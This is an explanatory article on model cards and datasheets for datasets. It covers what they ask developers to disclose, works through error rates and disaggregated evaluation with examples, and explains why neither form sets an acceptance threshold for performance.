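# Model Cards and Datasheets for Datasets: What They Disclose and Why They Set No Performance Thresholds

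## What are model cards and datasheets, and what problem were they meant to solve?

Model cards are structured documents that describe machine-learning models, and datasheets do the same for datasets. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and a dataset is a collection of such examples. In a model card, the developer states the trained model's intended use, its test results for different groups of people, and its limits. In a datasheet, the creators of a dataset answer a list of questions about why and how they made it, what it contains, and which uses they advise against. Researchers proposed both forms in 2018, and nobody was obliged to use them. A completed model card may hold dozens of measurements, but neither form has a place for the minimum result a model must achieve before anyone uses it.

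### The state of documentation in 2018

By 2018 models and datasets moved easily between organisations. A team could download someone else's public dataset, train a model on it, and sell access to the model through an API (an interface through which one company's software sends requests to another's). Customers who built products on the model were then two or three steps removed from anyone who knew where the data came from. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) argued that many datasets came with little or no information about the settings in which they were collected or the populations they represented, and that most commercial APIs came without details of recommended use or testing. Toolkits such as Google's Cloud AutoML made these gaps more worrying, because they let people with almost no training in machine learning build their own models.

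Figures from related work partly support this. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) cites two surveys of papers at language-technology conferences, in which between 33% and 81% of the papers did not name the language they studied. The unnamed language seemed in every case to be English. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) reports its own anonymous online survey on how people examine data before they build a model. About 47% of respondents said they did some analysis of this kind, and 74% said that their organisation had no explicit best practices for it. Such a survey is weak evidence about a whole profession, but its results support the same conclusion.

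Both founding papers cite *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. The study used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale. The services mislabeled 6.3% to 12.1% of all the faces, but 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

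Photo quality was an obvious alternative explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at the South African portraits alone, which had consistent lighting and pose and a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern, and every one of those portraits that Microsoft's service misclassified was of a darker-skinned woman.

A single average had hidden all this, and the usual test sets made it harder to notice. IJB-A, a benchmark that the US standards institute NIST released in 2015, aimed for geographic diversity, but darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of its subjects. A classifier that got a third of them wrong would lose only about one and a half percentage points of overall accuracy, which a developer could easily attribute to blurry photographs.

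Customers could not have learned of the problem from the vendors either. None of the three reported results on existing gender-classification benchmarks in its documentation. Microsoft said its algorithms "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) made the general point that people considering a model for a particular job had no way to find out about such problems beforehand. Researchers had found systematic errors in commercial models for faces, criminal justice and toxic comments, but only after the models were in use and the people affected had reported their experiences.

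It is less clear whether a documentation form would have helped. Buolamwini and Gebru could see only what the vendors had published, and a vendor that never broke down its results by skin type would have had no such breakdown to disclose. To be useful, a document had to make developers look for such errors and report what they found to downstream users.

### The datasheet and the model card

Gebru and six colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, posted the first draft of "Datasheets for Datasets" on 23 March 2018. They took the name from the datasheets that accompany electronic components. The draft proposed datasheets for commercial APIs and pretrained models as well as datasets, but the final version, published in *Communications of the ACM*, covered only datasets.

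The creators of a dataset normally write its datasheet, because only they know much of what it asks for. When Gebru and colleagues filled in a sample datasheet for a dataset that other researchers had made, they had to mark some answers as unknown. They wanted writing a datasheet to make creators reflect on their assumptions and on possible harms, and perhaps change their plans, so they opposed automating the process. A datasheet's main readers are "dataset consumers", the people deciding whether to train or test a model on the data, who need enough information to choose well and avoid accidental misuse. Policy makers, investigative journalists and the people whose data is in the set might also find it valuable.

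The model card followed later in 2018. Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, including Gebru, who was by then at Google like nearly all the others, wrote the proposal and presented it at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. They meant the card as a companion to the datasheet. It is a record of one or two pages, in nine sections, that a developer releases with a trained model. Its most distinctive feature is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting test results separately for groups or conditions instead of as one average. The groups include combinations, such as older women or darker-skinned men, because Buolamwini and Gebru had found the worst errors in one such combination.

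Mitchell and colleagues hoped model cards would reach engineers who build products around a model, organisations deciding whether to adopt it, policymakers, and people affected by its output, who might use the card to pursue a remedy. They wanted readers to compare candidate models before deployment, on fairness as well as on traditional measures. However, developers write the cards for their own models, and Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's accuracy and usefulness depend on the developer's integrity.

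### Related documents

Several similar kinds of documentation appeared within a few years, with names that are easy to confuse. A data statement, which Bender and Friedman designed for language data, records whose speech or writing a dataset contains and who labelled it, including their age and native language. The dataset nutrition label of Holland and colleagues is more like a dashboard. Its modules summarise a dataset before anyone trains a model on it, and software can fill in some of them from the data itself. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), from a team at IBM Research, proposes a document for the finished AI service, which may combine many models. The supplier describes the service's purpose, performance, safety and security for customers to examine. Google released a data card, a lightweight datasheet, with its Open Images collection, and *Data Cards* (2022) developed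 the idea into a general framework with templates.

The term "system card" has had two meanings. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022), in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, proposed the system card at Meta as an overview of how the parts of a machine-learning system interact. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explained that the same kind of image classifier may flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, so readers learn little about either product from a card for the model alone. Meta's pilot card explained how Instagram ranks a user's feed. Frontier AI companies now use the name for the long report they publish with a new model, covering tests of its capabilities, its safety and its safeguards. OpenAI credited both model cards and system cards as inspiration in a footnote to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*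 (2023), which accompanied an image generator. The form is still in use, as in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026).

### The four error rates

Readers need some vocabulary to understand the numbers in a model card. A spam filter, for example, answers "yes" (spam) or "no" (genuine) for each incoming email. Its developer might test it on 1,000 emails that people have already sorted by hand.

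| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Genuine | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this table a confusion matrix. The filter mistakenly flagged 20 genuine emails (false positives) and let through 30 spam emails (false negatives). Dividing each of these counts by its row total or its column total gives four error rates.

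- The false positive rate is the share of genuine emails that the filter wrongly flags: 20 out of 800, or 2.5%.
- The false negative rate is the share of spam that the filter misses: 30 out of 200, or 15%.
- The false discovery rate is the share of flagged emails that are in fact genuine: 20 out of 190, or 10.5%.
- The false omission rate is the share of emails let through that are in fact spam: 30 out of 810, or 3.7%.

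The column-based rates, false discovery and false omission, depend on how much spam arrives as well as on the filter. If the same filter is used in an office where only 40 of 1,000 emails are spam, and its false positive and false negative rates stay the same, it flags 34 spam emails and 24 genuine ones. Its false discovery rate rises from 10.5% to 41%. A reader would therefore want a card to list all four rates, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

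### Decision thresholds and acceptance thresholds

A typical spam filter gives each email a score, say from 0 to 1, and treats the email as spam if its score is above a chosen cut-off, called the decision threshold. Suppose the table above comes from a decision threshold of 0.5, and the developer raises it to 0.9. The filter now flags only the emails with the highest scores, 120 of them spam and 6 genuine. The false positive rate falls from 2.5% to 0.75%, while the false negative rate rises from 15% to 40%. Setting a decision threshold means trading one kind of mistake against the other, and Buolamwini and Gebru objected that the face-analysis companies had made this trade for customers who could not adjust it.

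Suppose that a law firm will install the filter only if it wrongly flags no more than 1% of genuine email, because missing a message from a court could cause a client to lose a case. That 1% is an acceptance threshold, the value that a metric must reach, or must not exceed, before someone may release, buy or use a model. The filter fails the firm's requirement if it acts at a decision threshold of 0.5, but passes at 0.9, where the developer measured a rate of 0.75%. The firm has set no limit on missed spam, though it may later find that it needs one.

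Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to report the decision threshold and explain why they chose it. Their sample card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, reports every result at a threshold of 0.5, where all four error rates lie between 0.04 and 0.14. The card lists several intended uses, including adding cartoon smiles to pictures and describing images for blind people, but doesn't state an acceptable error rate for any of them. A datasheet has no decision threshold to record because a dataset makes no decisions, and it also doesn't specify how many errors in the data would be too many.

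Some of the older documents that inspired these forms included a standard for comparison or referred to one. The US food label, which Holland and colleagues used as a template, compares nutrient amounts with a recommended Daily Value. IBM's FactSheet is based on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer gives written assurance that a product meets a specified standard. Arnold and colleagues wanted standard metrics and test conditions for AI services so that suppliers could not pick the ones that made them look good, but these would not in themselves set a required level of performance.

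The Partnership on AI, which brings companies and other groups together to write guidance on such documentation, advises developers to convey that whether AI works "is not binary" and depends on the use case and the measure of success. An organisation deciding whether to sign a contract still has to answer yes or no. The model card gives it the decision threshold and the measured results, but not the acceptance threshold. The two proposals left open who, if anyone, supplies that figure and how much the documents can accomplish without it.

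## What does a model card ask a developer to report?

Mitchell and colleagues divided the model card into nine sections, with suggested prompts that developers may adapt to their own model. The sections on factors, metrics, evaluation data and quantitative analyses determine which numbers a reader sees. The other five give the background needed to interpret those numbers. The answers can be thorough, as in the card that Bazarevsky and Kartynnik (2021) published at Google for a small model that finds faces in smartphone pictures.

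### Model details and intended use

Under Model Details, the developer states who built the model, when, which version it is, what type of model it is, how they trained it, what licence covers it and where to send questions. The developer's name may point to a conflict of interest, the date indicates which techniques and data were probably available, and the version number lets readers match known bugs to the right release. Companies may withhold proprietary training methods. An entry as short as "Neural network, 2021" would technically fill the section, but Bazarevsky and Kartynnik give the exact date, the architecture, the file size (1.1 megabytes), the dimensions of the input image and the model's speed on particular phones.

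Intended Use covers the tasks and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues borrowed the idea of listing out-of-scope uses from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or part of a word. If a developer writes only "face detection", the reader has to guess the model's limits. In their card for a face detection model, Bazarevsky and Kartynnik rule out counting people in a crowd, detecting faces more than about five metres away, and any surveillance or identity recognition. Someone planning to use the model with a camera above a shop entrance could tell from this list that it was unsuitable.

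### Factors

Factors are characteristics of the people, equipment or surroundings that may change how well a model works. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish groups (such as age bands or skin types), instruments (such as the camera or microphone) and environments (such as lighting or humidity). They ask the developer to report which factors could foreseeably matter, how the developer determined this, and which factors the card gives results for.

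If the factors that may affect a model's performance differ from the factors the developer tested, the developer should explain why. The developer of a face detector may know that skin type matters but have no test photographs with skin-type labels. If the developer admits this in the card, a prospective user knows to test the model across skin types before relying on it. If the developer lists only the factors they tested, the reader can't tell whether they overlooked skin type or considered it and lacked the data.

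When developers sort people into groups, Mitchell and colleagues recommend using labels that those people chose for themselves, or else making clear that the labels record someone else's perception. They acknowledge that it is not always clear whether a dataset should label race or gender at all, and they advise developers to consult privacy and legal experts.

A model card should name specific groups and conditions, because readers can't act on a sentence such as "performance may vary across demographic groups." Bazarevsky and Kartynnik, for example, list 17 geographic regions, two categories of perceived gender presentation and five of skin tone. They merged the two lightest skin types on the standard medical scale because annotators had trouble telling them apart in photographs. They also state how far a face may tilt and how small it may be in the picture.

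### Metrics and decision thresholds

In the Metrics section, developers name their performance measures and explain why they chose them over others. The spam filter in the earlier example classified 950 of 1,000 emails correctly, so its developer could truthfully report 95% accuracy without mentioning that it missed 15% of the spam. Developers should list all four error rates and say which they prioritised. The people who run a surveillance system may care most about a low false negative rate, because they don't want to miss anyone, while the people under surveillance may care more about a low false positive rate.

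Some models produce something other than a yes-or-no answer. For a speech recogniser, a developer could compare the share of words it gets wrong across groups of speakers. For a translation system, they could compare scores that measure how closely its output matches human translations.

Under the next prompt, the developer reports which decision thresholds they used and why. Mitchell and colleagues would ideally like a digital card to include a slider that shows how the results change with the threshold. Google's *Face Detection*, an interactive card for another face detector, comes close. It plots recall, the share of real faces that the model finds, against the decision threshold for faces of different sizes. A reader can see how many more faces the model would miss if reporting one required a higher confidence score.

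Explaining a threshold takes more thought than reporting it. An answer such as "0.5, the default" doesn't address the consequences. The spam filter's developer might instead write that they chose 0.9 because customers mind losing a genuine email much more than seeing an unwanted one. This answers the prompt well, but it doesn't establish whether wrongly flagging 0.75% of genuine email is acceptable.

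Developers should also explain how they calculated each result and how much it might vary, for example by giving a confidence interval or averaging several training runs.

### Evaluation data and training data

The developer next names the test datasets, explains why it chose them and describes any preparation, such as cropping images. Mitchell and colleagues want at least some of this data to be public so that other people can use it. They also recommend testing on both typical and difficult cases. For example, a company building a model for a workplace where the staff are much alike could test once on people who resemble the staff and again on children, older people and others from outside the workplace.

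The choice of test data can greatly change a result. Bazarevsky and Kartynnik report precision, the share of detected faces that are real. On photographs with exactly one face, average precision was 99.8%, so about one detection in 500 was false. On the regional test set it was 89.3%, or about one false detection in nine. The regional set included pictures with several faces and pictures with none, which probably explains much of the difference. Someone who saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate the model's precision in a busy street.

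The Training Data section should ideally be as detailed as the section on evaluation data. If a contract or commercial secrecy prevents this, Mitchell and colleagues ask for basic information about how the data is distributed across groups, which a description such as "a large proprietary dataset" does not provide.

### Quantitative analyses

The developer reports results for each factor separately (unitary results) and for combinations of factors (intersectional results). To explain why combinations matter, Mitchell and colleagues describe a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against them because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white, and the Black factory workers were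 all men.

The spam filter could have a similar problem. Suppose its developer sorts the 800 genuine test emails by language and by whether the recipient has heard from the sender before, then counts how many the filter wrongly flagged in each group.

| | Known sender | First-time sender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9 of 500 (1.8%) | 3 of 100 (3%) | 12 of 600 (2%) |
| Spanish | 2 of 150 (1.3%) | 6 of 50 (12%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
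| Total | 11 of 650 (1.7%) | 9 of 150 (6%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) |

Judging by the totals, the filter appears to do somewhat worse on Spanish emails than on English ones, and worse on first-time senders than on known ones. Only the results broken down by both language and sender show that nearly all of the trouble with Spanish emails comes from first-time senders, whose emails the filter flags 12% of the time.

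But that figure comes from only 50 emails. Its 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 24%, compared with 1.6% to 3.8% for the whole test. Each further split leaves fewer examples in each group, which is why Mitchell and colleagues consider confidence intervals especially important for disaggregated results. Bazarevsky and Kartynnik's model found 98% to 100% of faces in each of the five skin-tone groups, with 100 single-face images per group. The gap between the best and worst groups is two missed faces, which could easily be due to chance.

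Comparing groups also lets a reader check the model against common definitions of fairness. A model meets equality of opportunity if its false negative rate is the same for every group, and equality of odds if its false positive rate is also the same. Both definitions only compare groups with one another, so a spam filter that missed half of the spam in every language would still meet equality of opportunity. Measured rates are rarely exactly equal, and Mitchell and colleagues don't specify how large a gap a developer may tolerate.

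Some developers have added their own judgement of the results. In its face-detection card, Google described gaps in recall of less than 3% between skin tones, genders and age groups as "relatively small". For a model that separates people from the background in selfies, Google set a human benchmark by having seven annotators outline the people in the test images again. Their outlines overlapped by 98.74%. The model averaged 96.57% across 17 regions, with a gap of 1.75 percentage points between the best and worst regions.

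### Ethical considerations and caveats

Under Ethical Considerations, Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to report whether the model uses sensitive data, whether it could inform decisions about matters such as health or safety, and what they did to reduce risks. Developers should also try to identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. If they can't tell, they should write that they considered the risks but that these remain unknown.

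In their model card, Bazarevsky and Kartynnik warn against using their model for life-critical decisions and state that the people in their images had consented. These disclosures are more specific than a remark that any AI model may be biased, which could appear in any card. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, found that concrete ethical measurements were among the scarcest information in published cards.

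The last section, Caveats and Recommendations, covers anything not reported in the earlier sections. The developer might list groups missing from the test data, further tests needed in light of the results, or the features of an ideal test set.

### The smile detector

Mitchell and colleagues' first sample card describes a smile-detection model trained and tested on CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs. They list gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as factors that may be relevant, but report results only for gender and age because no public dataset of smiles had labels for the others. Some of their answers are weak. They justify the choice of data only by saying that it served as "a basic proof-of-concept".

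"Model Cards for Model Reporting" justifies the decision threshold of 0.5 for its smile classifier by noting that all four error rates fall within the same range there. This reason is based on the balance between types of error and isn't tied to any particular use. Wrongly labeling a face as smiling is trivial in an app that draws cartoon smiles, but the same error could mislead a blind person who relies on the model to describe a photograph of a friend.

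The card includes 95% confidence intervals calculated by bootstrap resampling. The developer draws many new test sets at random from the original one, allowing repeated examples, and calculates the error rate on each. The middle 95% of these error rates forms the interval.

The false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for other groups, so when the model labels an older man as smiling, it is more often wrong. Men as a whole have a higher false negative rate, so the model more often misses their smiles.

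One possible explanation for the finding about older men is that they smile less often in CelebA. A smile detector will have a higher false discovery rate for a group that smiles less, even if its false positive and false negative rates are the same for everyone, just as the spam filter's false discovery rate rose in an office that received little spam. Mitchell and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and a reader would have to compare the groups' false positive rates to check it.

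"Model Cards for Model Reporting" concludes that using its example smile detector with a diverse audience "may not be advisable". It says the model may be most useful where detecting a smile matters more than detecting its absence, as in an app that picks out fun moments from a photo collection, and it suggests further training on images of older men. These recommendations are sensible, but they are based on a comparison between groups, not on a maximum error rate.

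### The toxicity classifier

The second sample card covers a model behind Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments by how likely people are to find them toxic. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. According to the card, the model can support human moderators and give feedback to people writing comments, but Jigsaw did not intend it for fully automated moderation.

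The card focuses on terms for sexual orientation, gender identity and race. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that early classifiers gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In the training data, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, and the models had learned to associate it with toxicity.

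To measure this, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw wrote toxic and non-toxic template sentences and inserted many identity terms into each. For example, "I hate all ___" is toxic whichever group fills the blank, while "___ people are just like everyone else" is not. The test set had 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so any difference in the scores must come from the term. Mitchell and colleagues used a version of this test set that also combines identity terms.

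They reported the results as pinned AUC, which builds on a common measure, AUC (area under the curve). A model's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC needs no decision threshold, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Calculating AUC separately for each group can hide the bias, however. Suppose a model gives a harmless comment about short people a score of 0.6 and a toxic one 0.9, while the equivalent comments about tall people score 0.1 and 0.5. The toxic comment scores higher within each group, so both groups have an AUC of 1. But the harmless comment about short people scores higher than the toxic comment about tall people, so a moderator working from the top of the list would reach the harmless comment first.

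Pinned AUC brings such errors to light by mixing each group's comments with comments from the whole test set:

pAUC(t) = AUC(s(Dₜ) + s(D))

Here s(Dₜ) is a sample of the comments that contain the term t, and s(D) is a sample of the same size from all comments. Dixon and colleagues illustrate the measure with an invented model that scores every comment containing "short" too high. Ordinary AUC is 0.93 for "tall", "average" and "short". Pinned AUC is 0.84 for "tall" and "average" but 0.79 for "short", so pinned AUC shows which group the model treats differently.

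"Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification" summarises a whole model's bias by adding up the differences between each term's pinned AUC and the overall AUC. A smaller total means less bias. The paper treats similar values across groups as more important than the values themselves, and it sets no limit above which a model is too biased to use.

Mitchell and colleagues' card compares versions 1 and 5 of the classifier. Version 1 performs poorly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", while version 5 performs much more evenly across terms. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that models can change drastically over time, so developers should update the card with every release. They also suggest that routine cards might help teams find such biases earlier, although users had noticed this problem and the Perspective team had worked on it before the card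 appeared. They call version 1's performance "low" but don't state a minimum that Jigsaw should have required before release.

*Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) later warned that the metric can obscure some kinds of bias unless the tester carefully controls the mix of toxic and harmless comments in each group. The template sentences have a controlled mix by design, but real comments do not. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) proposed three separate measures instead. The first is the ordinary AUC within a group. The second compares the group's harmless comments with toxic comments from the rest of the data, and a low value means that the model tends to score the group's harmless comments as too toxic. The third compares the group's toxic comments with harmless comments from the rest of the data, and a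 low value suggests that the model scores some of the group's toxic comments as less toxic than they are.

Perspective's customers choose their own decision threshold, and VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity* reports that most set it between 0.7 and 0.9. A newspaper that holds back comments scoring above 0.8 would want to know how many harmless comments containing "gay" it will hold back. It can't work that out from the pinned AUC, because that measure ignores the threshold.

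### The template on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company, runs the Hub, a website where people publish and download models. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a model card on the Hub is the README file that accompanies the model. Developers write it in Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and links. The file begins with a block of labelled fields in YAML, a format that software can read. Visitors can filter their searches by these fields, which include the licence, the languages, the training datasets and any earlier model that the developer adapted.

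Hugging Face released an updated template in 2022 with a guidebook that Mitchell co-wrote. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* keeps most of the original subjects but rearranges them. One Evaluation section now covers test data, factors, metrics and results, and "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" takes the place of Ethical Considerations. There are new sections on environmental impact and on how to start using the model. Hugging Face marks the following prompts as optional:

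- who shared the model, which model it derives from, and links to its code, paper and demonstration
- downstream uses, meaning uses after further training or inside a larger product
- the training procedure and technical specifications
- a societal impact assessment, covering subjects such as child safety and violence
- work on explaining how the model reaches its outputs
- the citation, glossary, card authors and further information.

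Out-of-scope uses, risks, training data, test data, factors, metrics and results are not marked as optional. This makes little practical difference, because Hugging Face's *Building a model card* says developers can publish a model without a card, or write one and leave out sections.

The bigger change is that the template has no prompt for the decision threshold, confidence intervals or intersectional results, though *Building a model card* advises developers to state the threshold they used or report results at several thresholds. The template still describes disaggregated evaluation as the ideal, but Hugging Face acknowledges in it that developers mostly use the evaluation section for aggregate benchmark scores.

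Hugging Face has also tried to make cards easier to write. In its *User Studies*, eight respondents, including engineers, a lawyer and a research intern, generally found the sections on uses and on limitations and risks the hardest. The company responded with suggested text for the bias and risk section, based on existing cards for similar models. This may help beginners start, but a developer who accepts the text unchanged has disclosed nothing specific to their own model. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* now offers a tool that lets an AI coding agent handle both the card and the upload.

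InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes a separate system for benchmark scores, which collects them from model pages and displays them on public leaderboards. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the only required fields are the benchmark, the task and the value, such as 0.412 on a set of difficult science questions. The developer can add a date, a source and a note on the test conditions, but the format has no dedicated field for a subgroup, a confidence interval, a decision threshold or a minimum acceptable score. Anyone may submit a result for any model, and a "verified" badge marks scores from tests that ran on Hugging Face's own computing service. The badge gives readers more reason to trust a score, but the score is still a single average of the kind that Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break down.

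## What does a datasheet ask about a dataset?

A model card has one section on training data, but a datasheet covers a dataset at much greater length. The January 2020 version by Gebru and colleagues has 53 questions in seven groups, not counting the "Any other comments?" at the end of each group. Dataset creators should read all the questions before collecting data and answer each group at the matching stage of the work. They may skip questions that don't apply and adapt others to their field.

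### The seven groups of questions

In these questions, an "instance" is a single item in a dataset, such as a photograph or a film review. The table gives two or three questions from each group, some shortened.

| Group | Sample questions | Numbers the answers may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | "For what purpose was the dataset created?" "Who created this dataset?" | None |
| Composition | "How many instances are there in total?" "Does the dataset identify any subpopulations?" "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" | Number of instances, share of each subpopulation, sometimes an error count |
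| Collection process | "Over what timeframe was the data collected?" "What was the resource cost of collecting the data?" | Dates, costs, energy use, pay, sampling probabilities |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | "Was any preprocessing/cleaning/labeling of the data done?" "Was the 'raw' data saved?" | None required, though creators may give their cut-offs |
| Uses | "Has the dataset been used for any tasks already?" "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" | None |
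| Distribution | "When will the dataset be distributed?" "Do any export controls or other regulatory restrictions apply to the dataset?" | Release date, fees |
| Maintenance | "Is there an erratum?" "Will the dataset be updated?" | How often updates come, how long the host may keep personal data |

Composition is the longest group, with 16 questions, and its answers provide most of the figures a prospective user would want. However, the question about errors requires only a description. A creator could validly answer either that a few labels are wrong or that the team rechecked 1,000 labels and found 34 mistakes. Gebru and colleagues set no maximum label-error rate and no minimum share for a subpopulation.

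Most of the other questions call for a written description, which a number often could not replace. For example, some creators reduce each text to a "bag of words", which records how often each word appears but not the order. Users then can't use the data for tasks that depend on word order, however many texts it contains. They learn this from the answers on preprocessing, and can recover the original texts only if the creators saved them.

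Some answers contain cut-offs. One of the two sample datasheets covers film reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee at Cornell University collected for research on telling praise from criticism. Where reviewers gave stars out of five, Pang and Lee labelled a review positive if it had at least four and negative if it had at most two, and they discarded the rest. Like a model's decision threshold, this cut-off determines which label a review gets, but it doesn't set how many wrong labels a user should accept. According to the same datasheet, nobody tested whether the reviews were a representative sample. This fully answers the datasheet's question, although a buyer with a minimum standard for sampling might reject the dataset because of it.

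Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, found that neither datasheets nor model cards cover security. For example, a dataset's creators could answer every question in a datasheet without describing how they guard against "poisoning", in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the data. Appel proposed adding a security section to both documents.

### Labeled Faces in the Wild

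The other sample datasheet covers Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of news photographs for testing how well face recognition systems can tell whether two pictures show the same person. Researchers, most of them at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, released the photographs in 2007.

According to the datasheet, the dataset has 13,233 images of 5,749 people, of whom 1,680 appear in two or more images and 4,069 in only one. The datasheet's summary table gives 5,649 people, which is presumably an error, since 1,680 and 4,069 add up to 5,749.

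The original creators did not publish the share of each subpopulation. Researchers at Michigan State University later had three crowdworkers judge the age, gender and race of the person in each image, and the datasheet reproduces the results.

| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| Male | 77.5% |
| Female | 22.5% |
| White | 83.5% |
| Black | 8.47% |
| Asian | 8.03% |
| Aged 20 or under | 1.57% |

It isn't clear whether these percentages are shares of images or of people. The datasheet's text describes them as a distribution of images, while the table labels them as percentages of subjects. The two readings could differ substantially, because the 1,680 people with several pictures have more than five each on average. For the youngest group, 1.57% would mean about 208 images or about 90 people.

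Under either reading, a company that wants to test face recognition for secondary schools would have reason to avoid the dataset. The decision would be harder for a company whose customers are 10% Black. It can see that the dataset comes fairly close to that share, but it has to work out for itself whether there are enough images to measure the error rate it cares about.

The datasheet refers readers to a web page that lists "a small number" of errors, including some incorrectly matched pairs. It gives no error rate, but adds that a picture may have the wrong name if the original news caption was wrong.

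Some of the narrative answers are more revealing. The creators used the Viola-Jones face detector on the news photographs, then manually removed anything that wasn't a face. A face the detector missed never entered the dataset. According to the datasheet, the detector may have made systematic errors by race, gender or age, and it picked up few faces from the side. The group shares don't show this problem because they describe only the faces the detector found.

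Other answers are poor. One question is about sensitive data, including data that reveals racial origin. The answer given is that nothing in the dataset is confidential because it all came from news stories. But a public photograph can still reveal someone's race, and the datasheet itself includes a table of racial groups. The question about ethical review is answered "Unknown".

The datasheet also has detailed instructions for testing a model. The user divides the test data into the ten subsets that the creators specified, trains on nine of them, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each subset has served as the test. If pᵢ is the percentage of correct answers on subset i, the user reports the mean accuracy and its standard error:

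μ̂ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) / 10

S_E = σ̂ / √10

Here σ̂ is the standard deviation of the ten percentages. A model with a mean accuracy of 90% and a standard deviation of 2 points would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. The datasheet recommends that users report the mean accuracy and standard error "at a minimum", but they could meet that recommendation with a model that is 60% accurate. The closest the datasheet comes to limiting use is advising against high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement, and it gives no accuracy figure for them.

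### How the questions got their wording

Gebru and colleagues revised the questions for about a year. They tested them with product teams at two large American technology companies and took comments from dozens of researchers, civil servants and lawyers.

After work with product teams, "Datasheets for Datasets" reworded its questions to discourage yes/no answers, so that dataset creators would not treat the list as a checklist. Many questions still begin with "Is there" or "Does the dataset", but then add a request such as "If so, please provide a description." A description tells the reader more than a ticked box, but it is harder to score, and two readers may disagree about whether it is good enough.

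An earlier version of the datasheet had a separate section called "Legal and Ethical Considerations". Product teams tended to avoid these questions when they were grouped together, so Gebru and colleagues spread them across the stages of the work. After feedback from outside lawyers, they also replaced questions that asked directly whether a dataset complied with regulations with factual ones, such as whether the people in the data knew about the collection, consented to it, and could later withdraw their consent. A lawyer could use the answers to assess compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, but the dataset's creators don't have to make that legal judgement.

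This was a sensible change, since an engineer's opinion on the law may be wrong and could expose the company to a lawsuit. It also removed questions about whether a dataset met a standard set by someone else. In the closest remaining question, creators describe the outcome of any ethical review, such as one by a university's review board.

Gebru and colleagues also state that a datasheet is not meant to prove a dataset's composition. Nor does it demonstrate construct validity, which means that the data measures what its creators intend. A reader can verify the share of women in Labeled Faces in the Wild by looking up the Michigan State study, but has to trust the creators for any figure without such a source.

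### The comparison with electronic components

Datasheets for electronic components are stricter than those for datasets. Vishay's *Standard Thick Film Chip Resistors* (2026) covers a family of resistors, small parts that limit the flow of current. A resistor's resistance changes as the part ages, and the datasheet gives the largest change allowed in each of several tests.

In one of these tests, the resistor runs at its rated power for 1,000 hours at an ambient temperature of 70 °C, in cycles of an hour and a half on and half an hour off. For the better of two stability classes, its resistance may change by at most 1% plus 0.05 ohms, so a 562-ohm resistor may drift by up to 5.67 ohms. After 8,000 hours, the limit is 2% plus 0.1 ohms, or 11.34 ohms. Another test lasts 56 days at 40 °C and 93% humidity.

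Vishay bases its limits on a European specification, EN 140401-802, and follows test methods from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical products. An engineer can therefore compare its resistors with those of another manufacturer that follows the same specification. Vishay also checks every resistor before packing it, though presumably without the 8,000-hour test.

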